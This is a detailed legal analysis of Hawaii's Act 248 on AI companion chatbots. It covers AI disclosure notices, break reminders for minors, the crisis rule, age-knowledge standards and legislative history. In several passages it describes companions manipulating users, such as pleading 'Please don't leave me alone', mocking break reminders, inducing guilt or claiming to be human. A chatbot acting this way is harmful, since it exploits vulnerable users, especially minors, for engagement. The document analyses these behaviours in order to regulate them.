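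The FTC's policy on native advertising (ads that resemble the articles or posts around them) is a useful comparison because it also deals with content that passes for something else. The law firm Hudson Cook explains in *The Latest FTC Guidance on Making Clear and Conspicuous Disclosures* that a disclosure should use "simple, unequivocal language" and generally appear with the claim it qualifies, not on a later screen. "You are chatting with AI, not a human" meets that standard much better than "Some responses may be automated". A spoken notice must also be slow enough to follow.

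None of this guidance was written for AI companions, and the endorsement guides concern advertising. A rival bill, the Hawaii State Legislature's *H.B. No. 1782* (2026), would have required notices to known minors in age-appropriate language and in a form "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a minor". Act 248 has no such wording, but the FTC's practice of judging a disclosure from its audience's perspective leads to much the same result.

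### The rule for crisis conversations

Under a separate rule, when a user is seeking or receiving "crisis intervention services" for self-harm or suicide, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from making any statement that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are interacting with a human. The rule protects users of every age. It limits what the companion may say, so displaying a notice does not by itself satisfy it. A character that normally talks about its childhood and its day at work may have to stop when a user mentions wanting to die. The State Council on Mental Health warned that the distinction between machine and person may fade as suicidal thoughts worsen. This supports the rule's approach, since a notice from earlier in the conversation may by then have little effect.

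The Act defines "crisis intervention" broadly, as communication intended to give immediate support to a user who seeks help for, mentions or expresses self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A companion's own reply can fit that definition. But the rule adds the word "services", which the Act elsewhere connects with hotlines and text lines. An operator might therefore argue that the rule does not cover an ordinary chat about suicide, though that reading would leave the broad definition with little purpose.

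The rule replaced a wider ban in the Hawaii Legislature's first draft, which would have required reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from making any statement to known minors that would lead a reasonable person to think the chatbot was human. The draft's examples included explicit claims to be sentient or human, statements that "simulate emotional dependence" and romantic or sexual innuendo.

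In testimony for the 10 February hearing, the attorney general's office recommended deleting the ban. It warned that courts might treat the ban as a content-based restriction on speech. It also objected that the bill did not define the phrases about emotional dependence and innuendo, which increased the risk of arbitrary enforcement, but it did not call the ban on claiming to be human vague. The office accepted that the state had a "compelling governmental interest" in preventing chatbots from misleading people in this way, and it proposed the crisis rule to serve that interest. The Senate committees deleted the ban and added the crisis rule, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's report on the hearing. The crisis rule covers far fewer conversations than the original ban but protects adults as well as minors.

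The House later added new limits on what chatbots could say to known minors, and this time the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General did not ask for their removal. In its 1 April testimony, it suggested cutting one item as redundant and offered definitions of terms such as "emotional dependency" and "romantic relationship". Google asked the House to delete the whole provision. The conference committee deleted it and kept the crisis rule, so outside a crisis the Act itself does not stop a companion from telling a user, even a child, that it is human.

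## Notices to minors: a permanent label or an hourly break reminder

Subsection (b) of Hawaii's Act 248 lets operators choose how to tell a known minor that they are interacting with AI. An operator can display a permanent label, which the Act calls a "persistent visible disclaimer", or give both a notice at the beginning of each session and a break reminder at least once per hour of continuous interaction.

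The operator, not the user, a parent or the state, chooses between the permanent label and the hourly reminder. It does not have to announce its choice. It also does not have to use the same option in every product, so a company could use the label in its phone app and hourly reminders on its voice line.

Hawaii's rule that "or" can also mean "and" could in theory require operators to provide both the label and the timed notices. The subsection's structure makes that reading very weak. The word "both" groups the opening notice with the hourly reminder, and it would be pointless if the operator also had to provide the label.

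The label can be shorter than the other notices because it has to disclose only that the user is interacting with AI. The general notice must also say that the companion is not human. If a companion could be mistaken for human, the operator must also give a known minor the general notice, and a label reading "AI, not a human" would meet both requirements. The Act does not define "persistent", but a banner that fades after a few seconds, scrolls away with the messages or closes at a tap is not persistent in any ordinary sense.

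Because the label must be "visible", an operator cannot use it where there is no screen, as with some talking toys or an ordinary telephone call. The operator has to use timed notices instead, presumably spoken aloud. In practice, the Act makes break reminders compulsory only where a known minor uses a companion that has no screen.

### What each user receives

The table shows what an operator owes to each kind of user under subsections (a) and (b).

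| User | Notice that the companion is AI | Break reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Only if a reasonable person would take the companion for a human | None |
| Known minor, where the operator uses the permanent label | The label, at all times | None |
| Known minor, where the operator uses timed notices | At the start of each session and at least hourly | At least once per hour of continuous interaction |
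| Minor whom the operator does not know to be one | Same as for an adult | None |

An operator that shows a 13-year-old a clear line of text reading "You are talking with AI" throughout a six-hour chat has provided everything subsection (b) requires. A minor whose age the operator does not know is entitled to the same notice as an adult, so the notice minors are owed depends heavily on how operators learn users' ages.

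The label is also easier to run. It needs no timer and doesn't interrupt anyone. An operator can satisfy subsection (b) for all minors by showing the label to every user, without working out which users are minors. A company that earns more when people chat for longer also has an obvious reason to prefer the label to a reminder to take a break. The Act doesn't reward operators for choosing the reminder, so most operators of companions with screens will probably choose the label.

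### How public summaries describe the duty

Public accounts of the law are vague about the notices, though not wrong, so few people would learn of this choice from them. The release from the Office of the Governor of Hawaiʻi refers only to "certain disclosures" and to guidelines against "addictive software patterns targeted at minors", and mentions neither the break reminder nor the label. Digital Democracy's summary of the bill also refers to "certain disclosures". Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Green approves bills that cracks down on artificial intelligence* (2026) introduced the two AI laws signed that day as ensuring that people are protected and have tools for using AI, while Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting ‘deepfakes’* (2026) put the other law in its headline.

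The Hawaii House Democrats' summary of the final bill is more specific but less accurate. It presents disclosure as a general duty to users and omits the reasonable-person condition. It also credits the bill with protecting minors against "manipulative engagement techniques", although the conference committee had just deleted the clause that used those words. Two narrower rules remained, one on rewards and one on discouraging users from leaving.

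Some supporters expected minors to get reminders. In testimony for the 18 March hearing (Hawaii Legislature, 2026), Kris Coffield of the Imua Alliance listed "special disclosures and break reminders for minors" among the bill's requirements. John Lewin, head of the State Health Planning and Development Agency, praised the bill's "hourly reminders". Neither mentioned that an operator could use a label instead.

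The Hawaii State Legislature's conference committee report is the most authoritative of these documents and the most misleading on this point. Its list of amendments says the new wording requires disclosures at least once per hour when the operator knows that a user is a minor, but omits the alternative of a permanent label. It also misdescribes the wording that the committee replaced as a three-hour duty toward "a user". The last House draft of the bill limited the three-hour reminder to known minors and offered the same label as an alternative. Someone who read only the report would wrongly conclude both that legislators had taken a notice away from adults and that they had given minors an hourly one that no operator could avoid.

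### Whether the law's purpose supports a wider reading

A state lawyer might argue that known minors should get break reminders whichever option the operator chooses. In the Act's findings, the legislature criticizes manipulative design that lengthens use, and a label does nothing to limit time spent. The conference committee shortened the interval from three hours to one, which achieves little if most operators can avoid the reminder altogether. The committee also called the hourly disclosure a requirement in its report.

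The text weighs against this argument. Courts turn to purpose mainly when words are unclear, and "or" between two numbered options is clear. Every draft from 23 January onward included the label as an alternative. The conference committee rewrote the hourly clause but kept the alternative a few lines above it. Legislators also had a model without the label in the last version of HB 1782, which required timed notices and gave providers no other way to comply.

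The Act's findings also give less support for a strict duty than they seem to. Its stated purpose is a framework of "targeted, reasonable, and enforceable safeguards", which fits a flexible duty at least as well as a strict one. Other clauses address time spent with a companion, so that concern still has a remedy even though subsection (b) allows a choice between a permanent label and an hourly reminder.

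The conference report deserves limited weight because it contains another error besides its treatment of the interval. It describes another deletion as removing language that would have allowed "manipulative engagement techniques", but the deleted passage protected polite or encouraging expressions, neutral help and responses meant to keep users safe. A court that compared the report with the drafts would hesitate to use it against the plain words of the Act.

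The argument for extending reminders to adults is even weaker, because subsection (b) begins with the condition that the user is a minor. The Act's purpose is better suited to interpreting its undefined words. If a court must choose between two plausible meanings of "persistent", "session" or "continuous", the findings are a good reason to prefer the meaning that makes a child more likely to see the notice.

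### How the interval changed from one hour to three and back

The Hawaii State Legislature's first draft, of 23 January, required the reminder "at least every hour". At the first hearing, on 10 February, Nahelani Parsons, representing Google, asked for "every three hours" instead. Her testimony, in the packet that opens with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, gave only one reason, that the longer interval would match existing laws in California and New York and avoid "an unworkable patchwork of laws across the 50 states". No other witness at that hearing asked to change the interval, and Lewin's agency had specifically praised the hourly reminders.

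The two Senate committees tripled the interval between notices to three hours, as Google had asked. Their report, from the Hawaii State Legislature, oddly describes the change as "clarifying" that the notices should come every three hours. It gives no reason specific to the interval, but says the bill needed amendments to align it with similar laws in other states. That is close to Google's argument, though the report does not mention Google there. The Hawaii Legislature's *SB3001 SD1* (2026) was the first draft with the longer interval, and the next Senate draft and all three House drafts kept it.

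Google's argument had some force for a company that sells one product nationwide, but the laws set minimum frequencies, so an hourly reminder also satisfies a law that requires one every three hours. There was also no single national standard to match. In June, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) sorted the states into four categories by how often they required reminders and for whom. The two states that Google cited have both legislated again since Hawaii's law took effect. California's new laws include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). New York will prohibit a list of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors from January, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

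The longer interval attracted little attention in Hawaii. Lewin still praised "hourly reminders" in testimony for the 24 March hearing (Hawaii Legislature, 2026), about six weeks after the first hearing, although the draft before the committee set a three-hour interval. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance proposed pages of amendments at the same hearing but did not propose changing the interval. HB 1782, which Tobin preferred, also used three hours.

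The conference committee then restored the hourly interval without giving a reason in its report. Senator Jarrett Keohokalole chaired one of the committees that lengthened the interval in February and led the Senate negotiators who agreed to shorten it in the spring, so his role does not explain the reversal. The change may have been part of a trade, since the conference committee also dropped the broader limits on manipulative techniques, but nothing on record confirms that.

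### What the reminder must contain

The hourly message must cover both the break and the artificial nature of the conversation. No other reading makes sense, although the drafting is clumsy and literally says that the interaction itself gives the reminder. The message must also be clear and conspicuous, because that standard applies to everything in subsection (b).

A message such as "Time to take a break from this chat. AI is generating this conversation, and you are not talking with a human" meets the requirement. "You've been chatting for an hour" does not, because it doesn't suggest a break. "Remember, I'm an AI!" fails for the same reason. The opening notice only has to disclose that the user is interacting with AI.

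An operator that sends the reminder has met its duty, even if a teenager dismisses it and keeps typing. The operator does not have to pause the conversation, make the user acknowledge the reminder, suggest how long a break should last or delay the companion's next reply. The research on break reminders addresses whether such messages change how long people stay.

The Act also lets an operator choose whether to show the message as a notice from the app or have the companion say it in character. The second method is risky because the companion could undermine the reminder. If it says "They make me tell you to take a break, but I'd much rather you stayed", it mentions a break while urging the user to ignore it. That reminder would hardly be clear, and the message would breach the separate rule against discouraging minors from leaving. A companion that plays a human character would also have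 to break character to say that it is not human.

### When a reminder falls due

The Act defines neither "session" nor "continuous", which matters in any long evening of use.

Suppose an operator that uses timed notices knows that a user is 15. The user opens the app at 16:00, chats until 17:30, stops for dinner, and chats again from 17:50 to 19:30. The operator could count the hours in at least three ways.

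| Counting rule | Reminders due by | Longest time between reminders |
|---|---|---|
| The clock runs from the first message and ignores the gap | 17:00, 18:00, 19:00 | 60 minutes |
| The clock pauses during the gap | 17:00, 18:20, 19:20 | 80 minutes, including 60 of chatting |
| The gap ends the interaction and the clock restarts | 17:00, 18:50 | 110 minutes, including 90 of chatting |

The restarting clock fits the word "continuous" best. In ordinary speech, a conversation interrupted by dinner is not continuous, and the user has already taken the kind of break that the reminder recommends. But the Act sets no minimum length for a gap, so an operator that treated five idle minutes as the end of an interaction might never have to remind a teenager who chatted all evening with occasional five-minute pauses. The findings on manipulative design are a good reason to reject such a short cut-off.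 A twenty-minute cut-off is a harder case, and a court could decide it either way.

Messages the companion sends during the gap may also matter. Unprompted emotional questions are part of the Act's definition of a companion, so a message like "How's dinner? Tell me everything" at 17:40 is normal for the product. An operator whose software keeps sending such messages has a poor argument that the interaction ended.

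"Once per hour" could also be read more loosely, as requiring one reminder at any point in each clock hour. Reminders at 16:05 and 17:55 would then comply, although they are 110 minutes apart. Earlier drafts said "every hour" and later "every three hours", which sugg
est regular spacing more clearly. The conference committee changed the phrase without explanation. It probably meant nothing by the change, and an operator that relied on the new wording to show reminders more than an hour apart would be taking a needless risk.

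"Session" is just as open to interpretation. It could run from login to logout, from opening the app to closing it, or from the start of one conversation to the start of another. Login to logout works badly because phone apps often keep people logged in for months, so a user might see only one opening notice in all that time. Opening the app is a more sensible starting point. The Act's definition of a companion uses the phrase "prior interactions or user sessions", which suggests that the drafters saw these as different things. A 20-minute break for dinner might therefore end an interaction but not a session, and closing the app and immediately reopening it might do the reverse.

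On a role-play service, a user might spend 40 minutes with one character and then 40 with another. If the "AI companion" is the whole service, a reminder is due after an hour. But if each character is a separate companion, neither conversation reaches an hour, and a user who keeps switching may never see a reminder.

An operator may also learn a user's age partway through a session, for example if a user who started at 16:00 mentions at 17:15 that they are in tenth grade. The Act does not cover this case, but it would be sensible to give the missed notice at once rather than wait until the user next opens the app. It is uncertain whether the first hour runs from 16:00 or from 17:15, and including the break reminder in that notice would avoid the question.

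In the dinner example, an operator can satisfy every reasonable counting rule by ignoring the gap when it times reminders and also treating the user's return as a new session. The user would get opening notices at 16:00 and 17:50, and break reminders by 17:00, 18:00 and 19:00. Some operators will consider five short messages in three and a half hours another reason to choose the label.

### Outputs that discourage leaving

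Subsection (d) applies to known minors whether the operator uses the label or timed notices. One of its rules forbids an operator to let the companion generate outputs "to discourage disengagement", so the companion is not allowed to resist when a minor decides to stop. This rule matters more for a minor who never receives a break reminder.

HB 1782's narrower version covered an output only if it was personalized, came after the user had expressed an intention to stop, and was knowingly allowed by the provider. The Act has none of these limits. Both texts would cover a companion that answers "goodnight" with "Please don't leave me alone". Only the Act would cover a companion that tells a child to skip soccer practice and keep chatting before the child has said anything about leaving.

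The phrase "to discourage" could refer to an output's purpose or to its effect. Judging outputs only by their effect would make the rule too broad, since a good story with a cliffhanger also makes people want to stay. Judging them by what the operator intended would make the rule hard to enforce, because a language model can generate a plea to stay that nobody at the company planned. The most workable test is whether the output itself contains a request to stay, pressure to stay or an offer of a reward for staying.

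In one example from Tobin's testimony, a companion says it has made the user something special that they can see only "if you keep talking to me", which plainly discourages leaving. In another, it asks where the user was yesterday and says it was waiting. This complaint about a past absence may make the user feel guilty about the next one, but the Act does not clearly cover it. "You're the only person I talk to like this, my love" fosters attachment without mentioning departure, so it most likely falls outside the rule.

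The last House draft dealt with such lines more directly, requiring reasonable measures against techniques designed to foster prolonged interaction or emotional dependency, including artificial rewards, "simulated exclusivity" and pressure to continue. Tobin had also offered the committee wording from a Washington bill, since enacted, which covers statements designed to discourage breaks, as well as displays of loneliness or guilt when a user wants to stop. The conference committee instead chose a single short rule. It covers much less than the House wording, but is stricter in one respect because it is not limited to reasonable measures.

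The committee also deleted the House draft's protection for politeness and for safety-oriented responses. Losing the politeness protection matters little, because "Goodbye, talk to you tomorrow" does not discourage anyone from leaving. The lack of a safety protection could cause difficulty. If a 16-year-old writes that they are about to log off and hurt themselves, a humane reply might ask them to stay while the app finds a crisis line, which discourages disengagement if the Act is read literally. A court is unlikely to punish that reply, especially as the Act requires operators to make reasonable efforts to refer such users to crisis services. An operator can also reduce the conflict by giving the crisis number at once and urging the user to contact a person, without asking them to keep talking to the companion.

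The rule concerns what the companion generates, so it arguably doesn't cover a pop-up that a marketing team wrote in advance ("Leaving so soon? Your friend will miss you!"), which could be considered a feature of the app and not an output of the companion. The Act defines the companion as a system, which supports covering everything the app shows, but the word "generate" supports a narrower reading. A company would be unwise to use pop-ups for messages that the companion isn't allowed to generate.

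### Unpredictable rewards

The rule on rewards has been in the bill since the first draft. An operator must not give a known minor "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to encourage increased engagement. Slot machines raise the same concern, because someone who cannot tell when the next reward will come has a reason to keep playing.

A breach requires every part of the rule to be present. A badge for every seventh day of use or a fixed number of points per conversation does not break it, because the user knows when the reward will arrive. A companion that hands out virtual gifts at random moments probably does break it, if the gifts are enough like points and the operator meant them to keep people chatting. A purely verbal reward, such as sudden praise or a declaration of affection, is less certain to count, because "points or similar rewards" suggests something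 the user collects.

Google overstated the rule when it told legislators that the bill bans "gamification". An operator can still offer minors daily streaks, levels and leaderboards on a fixed schedule. The House draft's clause on "artificial rewards" might have covered some of these, but the conference committee removed it.

The rewards rule is further limited because the state must prove intent. Radji Tolentino of the state's Office of Consumer Protection objected to similar wording in the bill's clause on posing as a mental health professional, which then applied only to operators that acted "knowingly or intentionally". In the 1 April packet that opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, Tolentino pointed out that Hawaii's consumer law does not normally require proof of intent and that the phrase would make enforcement harder. The House judiciary committee removed the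 phrase, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's report on that hearing, but the intent requirement in the rewards rule stayed. Internal documents or tests showing that a random schedule increased use would help the state prove intent, but the state would first have to obtain them.

### Screen-time tools

The operator must also offer known minors and their parents and guardians tools "to manage the user's screen time and account settings". If the operator chooses the label, this is the only clause in the Act that requires it to address how long a minor spends with a companion. The rules on rewards and on leaving only restrict what the operator may do.

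The first draft required tools for managing privacy and account settings, but guaranteed them to parents only if the child was under 16. For older teenagers, the operator would decide what was appropriate based on the risks. The final wording, which closely follows Google's proposal, covers the parents of every known minor up to 17. It adds tools for managing screen time and no longer mentions privacy, although "account settings" may include some privacy settings.

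The word "manage" leaves the operator a good deal of freedom. HB 1782 was more specific and would have let parents set time limits, change a minor's privacy and account settings, and obtain high-level information about the child's use. Under the Act, a daily limit that a parent can set would clearly qualify. A chart showing hours of use probably would not by itself, since it lets a parent see screen time but not manage it. The conference report says operators must "automatically" make the tools available. That word is not in the Act, and even if it were, it would not require operators to switch the tools on. An operator can leave every account without a time limit until someone sets one.

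The Act also does not explain how the operator should identify a parent, or whose setting prevails when a parent and a child, who both get the tools, disagree. If a mother sets a limit of one hour and her 15-year-old can raise it to six, the operator has arguably complied with the Act's wording, but the tool does little to help the mother manage her child's use. The better reading is that a parent's limit should hold until the parent changes it. Tobin warned the House committee that families can easily ignore or avoid parental tools. That risk is greatest when a parent does not know that the child uses a companion, since the Act does not require the operator to tell them.

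## How an operator comes to know that a user is a minor

The permanent label, the break reminder and the other protections for minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age. The Hawaii Legislature worded this condition in two ways. An operator must give the notices if it has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and it must follow the rules on rewards, leaving and sexual content if it "knows or has reasonable certainty". The Act doesn't define either phrase, but they probably mean the same thing.

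An operator has actual knowledge when it is aware that the user is under 18. "Reasonable certainty" must cover something more, or the drafters would not have needed to add it. The most natural reading is that the operator has good grounds, beyond mere suspicion, to be confident of the user's age but lacks proof. The word "reasonable" also suggests that an operator with overwhelming evidence cannot escape its duties by saying it is unsure. US courts use the same phrase in lawsuits over lost profits, where plaintiffs need solid evidence but not absolute proof. That usage is only a loose guide because it concerns proof at trial, not a company's state of mind.

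The Act does not require an operator to find out a user's age, whether by asking for a birth date, looking for signs of youth or checking a document. The reason given in the findings is that regulation should "proactively avoid the mandatory collection of data", such as identity documents for age verification. An operator may still choose to collect such documents.

### Weaker and stronger standards

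California's companion chatbot law protects minors only if the operator "knows" their age, according to ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025). On its face, that standard is weaker than Hawaii's. COPPA, the federal privacy law for children under 13, also requires actual knowledge. But the FTC interprets this to include "willful disregard", where a company deliberately ignores clear evidence of a user's age, according to a student report from Georgetown's law school, *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025).

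Colorado's privacy law expressly mentions willful disregard and covers everyone under 18. A draft rule in Florida went further. Under it, a company willfully disregards a user's age if readily available facts should have made it wonder whether the user was a child and it failed to reasonably verify the user's age.

Constructive knowledge is a stricter standard still, covering what a company should have known. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance proposed a version for Hawaii, "should reasonably know in the course of business". The strictest approach is to make companies check users' ages. The rival bill, HB 1782, required "reasonable and proportionate" age assurance. Australia has mandatory minimum-age rules, under which Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts of under-16s, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

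An early draft of HB 1782 required the provider to give the notice whenever a minor used the service, even if it did not know the user was a minor. The attorney general's office objected that "it may not always be clear when a user is a minor" and recommended adding "knows or has reasonable certainty". Its testimony is in the 18 February packet that opens with testimony from the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs (2026).

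Hawaii's courts might borrow the FTC's reasonable-person test and its idea of willful disregard. Under willful disregard, an operator that told its staff to delete any record suggesting a user was 14 could be held to know the user's age. But the idea applies to a company that ignores evidence it has, and does not clearly extend to one that never gathered any.

### Five ways to learn a user's age

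Operators most often learn that a user is a minor from the birth date entered at sign-up. If that date makes the user 15, the operator has actual knowledge, or something very close to it, because few adults have a reason to pose as children. The same record shows when the user turns 18. An adult birth date is much weaker evidence, since children who want access have a reason to lie. The Georgetown students found that Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI all required a birth date before use. They also cited research indicating that millions of people had lied about their age to get onto platforms with a minimum age.

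An account linked to a parent's is stronger evidence, because a second person has confirmed that the user is a child. This should reach reasonable certainty even if the company's own records disagree. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* states that only the account holder can verify their age, so a parent cannot do it for a teenager. A company may run its verification that way, but if a mother writes to an operator that her son is 14, the operator will struggle to argue under Hawaii's Act that it does not know his age.

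App stores and operating systems can also supply an age signal. According to ZwillGen, a second California law, Assembly Bill 1043, requires them to collect age information from users. An app must then request the user's age range when the user downloads or launches it. The ranges are under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, and adult. Apple already offers a similar signal. Discord, a chat platform, lets users confirm their age group by allowing Apple's App Store to share an age range without an exact birth date.

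A signal that a user is under 18 plausibly gives an operator reasonable certainty, especially if a parent set up the device. The signal is less reliable on a shared family tablet, because it describes the account holder, who may not be the person typing. Hawaii's Act does not require an operator to request the signal, and ZwillGen notes that even California's law does not seem to cover chatbots that people open in a browser.

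A user's chat messages are harder to assess. A single "I'm 13" could be a joke or a line in a role-play, but if the user also mentions eighth grade, a bedtime and a teacher over several weeks, little doubt remains. The fact that no employee read the messages is a weak defense, particularly for AI companions, because the Act covers only systems that retain information from earlier conversations. If the companion's memory includes the user's school year, the operator holds that information and uses it to personalize the chat.

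The girl whose case prompted the law had registered as an adult and then told the chatbot that she was a child. Under California's Assembly Bill 1043, a developer normally relies on the age signal but must use its own information instead if that is "clear and convincing". Hawaii has no equivalent rule, so a court would have to decide whether the later statement outweighs the birth date given at registration. It usually should, because a child has a reason to lie about her age to get access but nothing to gain by later admitting it.

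Software that predicts age from behavior produces a probability, and it can be right about most users but wrong about many of those it flags as minors. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors, and that the software correctly flags 88 of them but also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 adults (5%). It is right about 94% of all users, but only about two-thirds of the 133 it flags are minors. A flag from that system alone would not amount to reasonable certainty, but a very high score or a flag supported by other evidence could.

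The Georgetown students found that some platforms also sent age data between app and server or let advertisers choose an age range. An operator that sells advertising aimed at users aged 13 to 17 can hardly deny knowing which users are in that group.

### How companies check age

Character.AI and OpenAI both start by predicting a user's age and ask for proof only from users who dispute the prediction. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Character.AI would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 and introduce an age-assurance system. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) reported that the system first estimates age from signals such as login information and activity on the platform, then immediately moves users it classifies as minors to a restricted version. To regain access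 to the unrestricted version, a user must submit a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company, and then a government ID if the selfie is inconclusive.

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the age the user gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When the company is not confident of someone's age, it applies the safer version of the product. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user discusses as a factor, and says a prediction can override the birth date given at sign-up. Adults can correct a mistake by sending Persona a selfie or an ID, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or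 an age estimate.

The help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder summarized in early 2026. OpenAI's system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, at a time when ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate held for all of them, the system would have missed about 12 million minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was also tagging some adults as teenagers.

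A test from autumn 2026 suggests that the system can miss even plain statements of age. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, used some accounts registered with an age of 19. Over many days, none of the accounts registered as adults switched to the teenage version, even after testers said that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. ChatGPT never asked any tester to verify their age. Testers working through prepared prompts may not use the product as real 13-year-olds do, so the result does not give a general error rate. But if an AI companion covered by the Act behaved this way, its acknowledgment of the user's age would be strong evidence against the operator.

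Google has told Hawaii's legislators less. In the 24 March packet that opens with Hayashi, Nahelani Parsons mentioned Family Link, Google's parental supervision service, but did not explain how Gemini identifies users under 18.

### An 80% chance of being under 18

Suppose an operator's software estimates an 80% chance that a user is a minor, and that its estimates are accurate. Of every 1,000 users with that estimate, 800 are minors and 200 are adults. The operator has three options.

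| What the operator does | 800 minors | 200 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the score as reasonable certainty | Receive the notices and the other protections | Receive notices they do not need, and may lose access to sexual content unless they prove their age |
| Does not treat it as reasonable certainty | Receive the general notice at most, and none of the other protections | Notice no change |
| Shows all of them the permanent label without deciding who is a minor | Receive the label but none of the other protections | See one extra line of text |

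An 80% score probably falls short of reasonable certainty in law, since the operator would be wrong about one in five users with that score. But suppose minors are 20 times as likely as adults to mention their own eighth-grade homework, and the software has not already counted such remarks. One mention then raises the odds that the user is a minor from 4:1 to 80:1, a probability of about 99%. An operator that still claimed to be unsure would be hard to believe, as would one that set its threshold so high that almost no child reached it.

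Whether an operator should show the notices is a separate question from whether the law requires them. With four minors for every adult, showing them does more good than harm unless an unnecessary notice harms an adult more than four times as much as a missing notice harms a minor. That is implausible for a line of text. An hourly reminder is more irritating, but still a small burden. Restricting content is a larger burden, because the adult loses something they want and may have to provide a selfie or an ID to get it back.

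An operator that moves a user to a version for teenagers gives the state some evidence that it believed the user was a minor. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company may do this out of caution when it is unsure of a user's age, as OpenAI does. The operator can avoid a dispute over what it believed by including the notices in that version.

### Does the standard reward ignorance?

Tobin told the House consumer protection committee on 24 March that an operator could avoid its duties to minors by never asking users' ages. Even if a user's language and behavior strongly suggested a child, Tobin said, the operator could claim not to know because the user had never stated an age. Brenna Leasor of Common Sense Media made a similar objection in testimony for 2 April (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026). Leasor pointed out that SB 3001 never required operators to estimate age, and compared this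 to a loophole that has made COPPA hard to enforce.

The technology industry objected on privacy grounds. In the same packet, Amy Bos of NetChoice argued that no workable method can confirm someone's age without involving their identity and personal information, so companies that fear liability would collect identity data from all their users. The Computer & Communications Industry Association cited France's data protection authority, which reviewed several methods of online age verification in 2022 and found none that was reliable, covered the whole population and also respected privacy. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It called its own checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one when it announced them, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

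These arguments are strongest against compulsory identity checks, which Tobin's "should reasonably know" standard would not have required. It covered information that an operator already has or could reasonably obtain in running its business. The standard still poses a privacy risk, because an operator worried about what it "should" know has a reason to scan intimate conversations for clues. Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection also had reservations about collecting data. In the 18 February testimony, Radji Tolentino called limits on the data companies gather the "keystone" of protecting children from long-term profiling.

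Bos also argued that "reasonable certainty" would itself push companies to check ages. That argument made some sense for HB 1782, which had a good-faith defense, but Act 248 has none. An operator that checks ages takes on duties for every minor it finds and gets no protection if it makes a mistake. Tobin was right on this point, at least about companies that want to do as little as possible.

Under Colorado's privacy law, a company that chooses to make a commercially reasonable estimate of a user's age is not liable if the estimate is wrong, though the law does not require age verification. A similar clause in Hawaii would have given operators a reason to estimate users' ages without making anyone produce an ID.

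### Giving every user the minors' notices

Showing every user the permanent label avoids much of this difficulty. Children who lied about their age and guests without accounts see it too, and the operator collects no extra data. Timed notices for everyone would also work, but adults would receive hourly reminders to take a break. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that people learn to ignore frequent notices, as they do with requests to accept cookies.

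This would remove the need to know a user's age for the notices, but not for the other protections. An operator could extend several of those to everyone by removing unpredictable rewards, stopping the companion from pressing users to stay, and offering screen-time settings on every account. Adults probably wouldn't miss anything they lost, though they might give the company less of their time and attention.

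Sexual content is different because many adults use companions for romance and sex, which the Act does not prohibit. An operator that wants to keep offering this must either separate adults from children or rely on not knowing which users are children. The Act permits the second option as long as the operator genuinely does not know.

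## Whether reminding people that a chatbot is AI helps them

A notice that a companion chatbot is AI can correct the false belief that a human is typing. It may also be meant to weaken the attachment of users who already know it is AI. Experiments give modest support to the first aim and much less to the second, although people who form relationships with chatbots usually know that they are talking to AI.

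### How often people mistake a chatbot for a human

Chatbots can pass for human when told to play a character. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a Turing test with nearly 500 participants. Each chatted with a human and an AI model at the same time, knew that one was AI, and had to pick out the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a specific character, and 36% of the time without that instruction. The conversations lasted five minutes, or 15 in a repeat of the study.

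Companion apps also give a model a character to play, so the 73% is the more relevant figure. But unlike most companion app users, the participants had no app name, store page or label to guide them.

People recognize a chatbot far more easily in an ordinary setting. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat briefly with a chatbot and then asked whom they had talked with. Between 98% and 99% said an AI chatbot, even in the group that had seen no label. Almost 30% of that group falsely remembered seeing one. People probably recognized the chatbot by its polished, fact-filled messages.

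Surveys of teenagers do not show how many mistake chatbots for people. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. At least two-thirds described a chatbot they often used as logical, accurate or warm. In the United States, 46% of boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend. The survey began by explaining what AI chatbots are, so the teenagers were describing their feelings about something they knew was software. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, around half of teenagers saw the bots as tools rather than friends, according to The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025).

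A notice may be worth showing even if users rarely mistake a chatbot for a human. Suppose two in every 100 users of a companion chatbot make that mistake. Showing everyone a notice would correct a serious error for those two, and the other 98 would only have to read a line of text that repeats what they already know.

### What changes when people believe they are talking to AI

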